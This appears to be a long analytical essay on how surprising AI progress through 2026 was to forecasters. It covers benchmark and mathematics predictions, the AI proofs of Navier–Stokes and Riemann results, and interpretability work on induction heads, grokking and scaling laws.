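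As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she had given up on this forecast by 5 March because of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor and had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If she was right, the outcome would be well inside a range to which she had given a 20 percent probability in January, so its surprisal would be at least 2.3 bits.

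The evidence for such a large revision was imprecise. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough for the model. Only 19 tasks were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could write enough longer tasks to measure horizons through the rest of the year, so the error in her January forecast became harder to measure as models improved.

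She had also chosen ten tasks, from playing video games to planning parties. She thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five by the end of 2026 and about a 20 percent chance of doing each of the other five, which amounts to expecting five in all. In mid-August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the year's hardest Olympiad problem, and had arguably done two more. She judged it still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

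Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed by mid-August isn't enough to establish this, since five tasks spread evenly over the year would have meant about three by then. Her estimate also relies on how close AI seemed to be to completing the remaining tasks. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her January forecasts would have looked less cautious if the list had included more tasks that were hard to specify.

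### A scenario that was too fast

Some detailed forecasts were too slow, but *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast. It describes how AI might advance from the first useful agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February 2026 and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 16 months.

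The forecasts in *AI 2027* erred in both directions. It predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted.

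The grade depends on how the graders average the predictions and which ones they include. The February figure was between 58 and 66 percent when Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, but 75 percent when they averaged over individual predictions. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. By then the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done badly, so faster progress may not account for all of the improvement.

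The grade is also a poor measure of how surprised the scenario's writers were. They presented *AI 2027* as one especially likely story, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than any person was 2030. If progress continues at three quarters of the scenario's pace, an AI that can replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. So progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* but still faster than Lifland expected.

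In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this pace was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and call it "very unexpected". Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, responds that people are revising their views too quickly, because the estimate measures the automation of AI research and not what that research will achieve.

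### Predictions that overshot

The best-known forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress came from famous people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code by then, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman thought AI agents might join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all four as missed and only one of its five settled predictions as correct.

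The list is short, its compilers picked "the loudest public predictions", and some of the verdicts depend on how they interpreted the predictions. They graded Hinton on the number of American radiologists, which grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well programs read scans in 2021, which was the other half of his claim.

Todd is kinder to the heads of AI companies, whom he finds only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is large for anyone planning for next year, though it may be small in the history of technology.

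Whether a forecast was solicited or volunteered helps explain whether it predicted too much progress or too little. Steinhardt, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people to answer set questions, so they also heard from people who expected little to happen. Musk and Hinton volunteered their predictions, and people who expect little to happen rarely do that. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that published predictions about that year mostly overestimated AI, and gives this kind of selection as one reason.

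The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start low and have far more room to rise than to fall. Metaculus users, who answer a wider range of questions, have a less consistent record. An early analysis found weak evidence that they expected more AI progress than occurred, while a later one from Open Philanthropy found they underestimated progress on benchmarks.

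Forecasts about society have often erred the other way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, recounts that it correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027* described China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but China's leading AI companies still compete. But most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

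## Was AI's progress in mathematics unexpected?

After arguing about GPT-3, Christiano and Yudkowsky made a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

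In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. The result had a surprisal of 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Christiano had calculated beforehand that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a correct prediction by Yudkowsky, which is generous because he gave it a probability of only 16 percent, though he was closer than Christiano. Some other people did better than both. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30 percent, calling the results so far "the thin edge of a wedge". On the prediction site Manifold, the price was 58 percent until one trader bet it down to 40. Even at 40 percent, gold would have had a surprisal of only 1.3 bits.

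Christiano's low figure came from an intuition that the hardest Olympiad problems are very hard for machines. He gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at one of these contests. He thought gold was more likely because a contestant can sometimes win it by solving four of the six problems, and an AI would have four years in which to get an easy set. He also wrote that there was practically no trend to extrapolate, since few people had worked on theorem proving. Losing the bet is therefore weak evidence against his general view that AI improves along measurable trends.

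Before the result, he had also written down how gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI progress suddenly becomes extremely fast, from 30 to 50 percent. Those are Bayesian surprises of about 0.08 and 0.13 bits. He had given odds of more than ten to one against gold, but it would have changed each of these beliefs by only about a tenth of a bit. He added that "we have the right to be surprised by an IMO challenge win", and that if this was wrong, his error bars were probably too narrow in general.

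### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has much harder problems than the olympiads, which are meant for teenagers. Its problems have known answers, so a program can mark them. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94 percent.

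AI passed Todd's forecast for 2026 a year early and came close to his forecast for 2030 more than three years early. The result was outside his forecast interval, but we can't calculate its surprisal without the full distribution. Steinhardt's forecasters had made the same kind of error about the MATH test in 2022. The repeated error is odd, because by 2025 anyone forecasting a mathematics benchmark could have looked up the MATH results.

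### Forecasts about unsolved problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the end of 2024. That record alone made it reasonable to expect a long wait for the next solution.

More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, which asked about problems of this rank. Todd gives their median date as about 2054. We can't infer from this what probability a typical respondent gave to AI succeeding by September 2026. A researcher with that median who thought AI was equally likely to succeed in every remaining year would have given about 4 percent, for a surprisal of 4.7 bits. A researcher who expected slow improvement at first would have given less, and one who was very unsure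 about the timing could have given more.

Several other forecasts do include probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7 percent by December 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. On the same site, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* set a deadline of July 2025, and 73 forecasters put the probability at 1 percent.

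AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The table gives the surprisal of each outcome as the question described it.

| Forecaster | Deadline | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | 2040 | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Before 2030 | 26.5% | 1.9 bits, if a journal publishes the proof in time |
| Todd | December 2027 | 7% | 3.8 bits |
| Metaculus, 73 forecasters | July 2025 | 1% | 0.01 bits, because it did not happen |

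The panel does well in this table mainly because its deadline was so distant. AI met the 2040 deadline 14 years early, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure that. The 73 forecasters do best, and they were right, but a person could have given 1 percent for July 2025 whether they expected success in 2026 or in 2100. A proper comparison would need each person's probability of success by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast is the closest to that.

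### What AI proved in 2026

The year's famous results came with some warning. In May, AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he posted the result on social media.

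The Millennium problem that AI solved in September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can grow without limit. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

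About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once and found it roughly 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

OpenAI's account also shows how its expectations changed during that week. The company began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and on several "easier" questions, including the Euler equations, a version of the fluid problem without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that version in about 50 hours, which OpenAI writes "surprised us". The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. This is better evidence of a change of mind than most recollections, because OpenAI moved its resources before it knew whether the larger attempt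 would succeed. The rumour was an exaggerated account of work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem.

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", he wrote (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge had guided the search from a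 simpler setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

On 2 December Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space, and the problem is whether every operator must map some smaller part of the space into itself. (In technical terms, the operators are bounded and linear, the space is a separable complex Hilbert space, and the smaller part is a nontrivial closed subspace.) An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and the proof passed all three separate checking programs used in the audit.

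### People who expected more

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted success on a problem of this rank. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for making it publicly more than a year ahead. But Todd doesn't report a probability or the reasoning behind the forecast, so it is hard to tell whether Schmidt understood something the surveyed researchers had missed or was just more optimistic about AI in general.

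*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) shows less foresight but gives better reasons. It dates from May, four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, and bets that AI mathematics was not about to plateau. Even if AI can find only proofs that take a short sequence of hints to reach, the commentary argues, that limit would last only if AI were for some fundamental reason much less efficient than people at searching through possible hints. It adds that people also find it very hard to reach proofs that need many hints. It predicts that AI will soon solve many problems whose difficulty people can't easily play down afterwards. The prediction has no date or probability, but the Riemann hypothesis is surely a problem of that kind.

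Others with the same evidence expected less. In August a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic itself, quoted in Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

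The proof that came three months later doesn't show that either statement was mistaken. Anthropic's was about particular techniques, so a proof by other means wouldn't contradict it. Neither statement includes a probability that AI would prove the hypothesis by November.

In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. That month, according to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), several mathematicians expected the big AI companies to "give up on mathematics soon".

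### The gap that forecasters assumed

Todd gives two reasons for his 7 percent. He didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* made a similar point about the gap, writing that proving a major theorem "requires quite different capabilities than winning an IMO".

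This belief was sensible. Someone who writes a benchmark problem knows that a solution exists and roughly how long the solution is, whereas an open problem may need ideas that nobody has had. Many good students of mathematics also never prove an important theorem.

The gap also existed, though it was smaller than Todd had feared. Epoch AI's FrontierMath project includes a separate set of open research problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that 10 of the 49 had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

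| Importance of the problem | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

AI scored 20 percent on problems that human specialists had failed to solve, compared with 94 percent on problems with known answers. The two most important successes both involved people. Still, no human mathematician would be expected to solve most of these problems either, and the score is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI cannot find anything new. The sample is too small to tell whether AI does worse on more important problems.

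### How surprising was each result?

The Navier–Stokes proof probably changed more beliefs than the Riemann proof did, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster in 2025 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that no large gap separates solving benchmark problems from producing new insight. If there is no large gap, AI has a 60 percent chance of solving Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027 and a 30 percent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. If there is a large gap, the chance is 1 percent for each.

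The forecaster's overall probability for Navier–Stokes is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 6.9 percent, about the same as Todd's. When AI solves it, the surprisal is 3.9 bits. The forecaster's belief that there is no large gap rises from 10 to 87 percent, a Bayesian surprise of 2.3 bits.

This forecaster would have given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 3.9 percent chance before September, but gives it 26 percent after the Navier–Stokes result. The proof's surprisal is then 1.9 bits instead of 4.7, and its Bayesian surprise is only 0.17 bits because the forecaster has already changed their mind. By December, the forecaster has hardly any doubt left for the invariant subspace result to remove.

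Real forecasters had more evidence than this one. Someone who took the unit distance result seriously in May, or the Jacobian result in July, would have been less surprised in September, while someone who only started paying attention in November would have been fully surprised by the Riemann hypothesis. Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that AI now produces research-level proofs at a pace that "would have seemed implausible only a few years ago". Such statements are usually weak evidence because people make them after the fact, but the December 2024 survey supports this one.

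The Olympiad gold is a milder case. It surprised Christiano, but was much less unexpected to the traders on Manifold, and he had said in advance that it would change his larger beliefs only moderately. The FrontierMath results surprised most of the panel, and should also have raised their estimates for open problems unless they were certain that the two kinds of problem were unrelated.

The results also differ in how well people can explain them. OpenAI can describe its vortex in a paragraph, and human experts have unpacked the proof of the weaker Riemann result. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument about invariant subspaces, then improved its presentation. But when Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the result was more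 than 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but even someone who had given AI a 90 percent chance of proving it would be no closer to understanding why it is true.

It is also unclear why the models became so good at mathematics so quickly. *AI and humanity's long conversation* suggests that without a theoretical understanding, benchmark scores are the best guide to what comes next. It favors First Proof, for which mathematicians submit statements from their own unpublished work, but First Proof is too new for anyone to extrapolate from its results.

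## Does knowing how a model works make its abilities less surprising?

Alan Turing answered a version of this question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Some people concluded that a machine could never take us by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency". He explained that he didn't calculate enough beforehand, or calculated carelessly. He would assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

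Turing thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. A child can know the rules of multiplication without knowing what 7,919 × 6,841 is.

Language models are an extreme case of this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every parameter of a neural network at every step of training, and that the difficulty is complexity, "not opacity". To produce one word, GPT-3 needs roughly two operations for each of its 175 billion parameters. A person doing one operation a second would take about 11,000 years. So mechanistic understanding requires not just the parameters but a description of what they do that is short enough for a person to reason with.

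Turing also noticed that prediction doesn't always depend on such a description. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict some of its behaviour.

### Emergence that wears off

Two definitions of emergence include surprise. *Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence* (1999), by Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère, proposed one for researchers who simulate living things. In a simulated flock of birds, for example, the designer writes rules for each bird, such as keeping close to its neighbours, matching their direction and avoiding collisions. An observer who knows these rules watches the flock split around a pillar and join up again. The flocking is emergent if the observer can't readily see how rules for individual birds lead to this behaviour in the flock, and is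 therefore surprised.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the other definition in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it arises from a lower level but is unexpected given the principles that govern that level. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the lower level even in principle. The abilities of language models don't seem to be strongly emergent, because anyone with the parameters and enough time could calculate every output.

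Under both of these surprise-based definitions, the flock's splitting stops being emergent for an observer who works out why it happens, although the program hasn't changed. Ronald and his co-authors allowed for this by asking how hard the gap is to close, so brief surprise counts for little. Krakauer and colleagues treat emergence as a fact about a system's organisation and dismiss unexpectedness to a human observer as a merely colloquial sense of the word. In 1997, Mark Bedau defined a weakly emergent behaviour as one that people can derive only by simulating the system, whether or not it surprises anyone.

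Surprise needs an observer, so a definition of it can depend on one, even though that would be a defect in a theory of what systems are like. The two definitions differ in what they require of the observer. Someone who has watched the flock a hundred times is nearly certain that it will split at the pillar but may still not see why. That person passes the 1999 test with hardly any surprisal left. Chalmers's version is closer to a forecast, since it concerns what someone would expect from the low-level rules alone.

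Unlike the flock, a language model runs on parameters that its engineers didn't write. OpenAI's engineers wrote the rule for training GPT-3, and training produced the parameters. Pachocki calls training a predictor on a huge body of text a simpler and "less interpretable process" than designing software for particular purposes. Explaining an ability therefore requires showing how the parameters produce the behaviour, and preferably also why training produced those parameters.

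### Copying a pattern from earlier in the text

Researchers have explained part of how models learn from a prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from earlier words to later ones. Some of these heads, which they named induction heads, continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

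Suppose a story mentions Tamsin Okoro and, a page later, the model has just read "Tamsin" again.

1. In an early layer, a head has given each word a record of the word before it. The record at "Okoro" shows that it followed "Tamsin".
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current word with those records and finds the match at "Okoro".
3. The head copies "Okoro" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

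The procedure works for names that never appeared in training, so it can't be simple recall.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while the loss dropped fast enough to leave a visible bump in its curve. To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The loss on the later token was less than 0.15 nats lower at the start of this period and about 0.4 nats lower by the end, and the difference barely changed after that. Single-layer models, which can't carry out the first two steps in succession, showed no such jump.

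The timing alone could be a coincidence, but when the researchers disabled induction heads in small models, most of the in-context learning disappeared. They also tested a prediction by altering the design so that each head could access the previous word directly, which made the early-layer step unnecessary. If induction heads caused the jump, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it sooner, and both did. For the largest models, the researchers showed only that the changes occurred together.

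This would have been little help to someone forecasting GPT-3. The advantage of about 0.4 nats was similar in small and large models, whereas GPT-3 was startling because it used examples so much better than smaller models did. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that this kind of few-shot performance depended mainly on heads other than induction heads across 12 models, especially the larger ones. These other heads encode the task that the examples illustrate, and many of them had started out as induction heads earlier in training. So the 2022 account described a real mechanism, which may have been a precursor of the more important one, but anyone who had extended it from small models to large ones would have been wrong about which heads mattered most.

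### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

The clearest explanation of a sudden ability comes from a much smaller network. Some networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly get the new ones right, a pattern researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

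Their network learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the others. It turned out to have learned some trigonometry. It represented each number as a position on several circles, combined the positions of the two inputs, a and b, and scored each possible answer c approximately by

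score(c) = Σ over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each k, or frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around one of the circles. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network used five circles, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one of them scores much lower on the others.

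Nanda and colleagues could then track this procedure separately from the memorised answers. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies, to see how well the trigonometry worked alone, and with the five removed, to see how much the network relied on it. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network mostly memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the trigonometric procedure, although its answers to new pairs were still poor. Over about the next 4,600 passes, a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs improved sharply.

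The sudden rise therefore came at the end of thousands of passes of steady progress. A gentler scoring rule wouldn't have revealed that progress, since the loss on new pairs also fell abruptly. The researchers had to look inside the network, and they knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had studied it after training. Another training run settles on different frequencies. Someone who repeated the experiment could forecast the jump by watching for any small set of frequencies to grow stronger, but this is a task whose solution is already known.

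Even that requires the network to learn the same method. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to a network's design could make it learn a different method for the same sums.

Larger models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. Five years after GPT-3 startled people by adding, this makes the ability less mysterious, but nobody has used it to predict how large a model must be before it can add. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that a faithful description of such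 mechanisms seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

### Predicting the loss without knowing why it falls

Kaplan's scaling curves are the reverse case. They made GPT-3's loss predictable, although nobody knew why the loss should follow a power law. Six years later, Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" what causes the power law or determines its exponent. They list several candidate explanations, including the geometry of the data and the way networks pack many features into limited space. No existing framework can reliably predict the exponent for realistic models from their data and design, though Simon and colleagues see early progress.

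One of the candidates would explain how smooth losses and sudden abilities can coexist. In 2023, Eric Michaud, a co-author of the 2026 paper, and his colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it can use most often. Suppose that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.07), and that lacking a needed skill always adds the same amount to the loss. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from lacking the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−0.07). Doubling the number of skills then removes a little under 5 percent of the avoidable loss, as on a real scaling curve, even if the model acquires each skill all at once.

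If this is right, a forecaster could in principle predict which skill comes next from how often text calls for each one, but nobody has a list of the skills. The model also assumes the exponent, so the frequencies themselves still need explaining.

### The bend of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's published losses showed how much a trend can leave unresolved when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Cotra and Denain's fitted lines meet in February 2026, and the later line falls seven times as fast as the earlier one. The table gives some of the values from Pachocki's essay, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities calculated from them.

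| | Loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Going from 0.76 to that last range would take about five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. Which rate to use depends on why the rate changed.

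gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, offers an unexciting explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then fixed the problem, and two years of ordinary human research paid off at once in a model known as Spud, in about March 2026. Larger training runs followed quickly because the computing power was already there. On this account the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems were doing much of the research, by contrast, the pace could hold or increase. The two stories fit the same 13 points.

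The bend might also be weaker evidence about models in general than it seems. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so putting more code into the training data could lower it without an equal improvement elsewhere. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test text is a small sample. In the blog's view, this probably doesn't explain the bend.

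Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes that OpenAI had plotted the losses against training compute instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it moved faster along the old scaling curve or found a better one. It would also help to know the curve's floor. Pachocki lists not knowing it as one of the limits of his proposal. With the exponent of 0.07 again as an illustration, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 on a fixed curve would take 13 times as much computing power if the floor is zero, and about 670 times as much if it is 0.5.

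Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave the abilities uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress between them almost entirely to later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model's successes on practice tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

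Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. The finding need not conflict with the earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, because that evidence concerned models trained on the same data, before further training made their abilities differ.

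A capable model can also have high perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words that contain Z.

Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on its vertical axis. This is fair for mathematics but too sweeping for forecasting in general, since OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems from much smaller models. No one is known to have published a forecast before 2026 that models would start solving famous open problems in mathematics when the loss on a sample of OpenAI's code reached 0.76, and it is hard to imagine what anyone could have based such a forecast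 on.

### Is a theory on the way?

Astronomers were once in a similar position. Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and for many purposes the description was enough. But Newton's theory also let astronomers use irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune, which Kepler's laws could not have done. Simon and colleagues cite Kepler's laws as one example of regularities that were found before they were explained, and expect deep learning to follow the same course. The theory they expect, which they call learning mechanics, would predict average quantities, such as the loss, from the process of training.

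Some explanations of how networks train do support predictions about new networks. One example involves sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Training moves the parameters downhill in steps whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. In a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that use the whole training set at each step, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. A researcher who chooses a learning rate of 0.01 can therefore predict, before training the network, that sharpness should settle near 200. Theorists now have a quantitative account of why it settles instead of continuing to rise.

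The most useful result in practice is the method for tuning a small network and reusing its settings on a larger one. It too relies on a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. Simon and colleagues concede that the underlying theory, which describes networks in the limit of infinite width, doesn't fully explain why the method works as well as it does at ordinary widths.

*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response from 2026, objects that learning mechanics has mainly explained things people already knew. Engineers told the reviewer that the academic theory hadn't helped them with language models, and the tuning method could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. The reviewer softened this a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more of the work on very wide networks and finding that practice had confirmed a line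 of its predictions. The same essay also describes a warning from that work. An early and mathematically beautiful theory of infinitely wide networks implied that their internal features hardly change during training, but real networks do learn features, and small ones can outperform their idealised counterparts.

A commenter on the review concluded instead that the important complexity may lie in the data. Almost anything made of many loose particles behaves like a gas, whereas the strength of a piece of metal depends on the details of the sample. Similarly, some properties of networks may be general, while others may depend on the details of the particular case. The reviewer wasn't persuaded that a theory of data would do better, and asked why an adequate explanation must exist at all.

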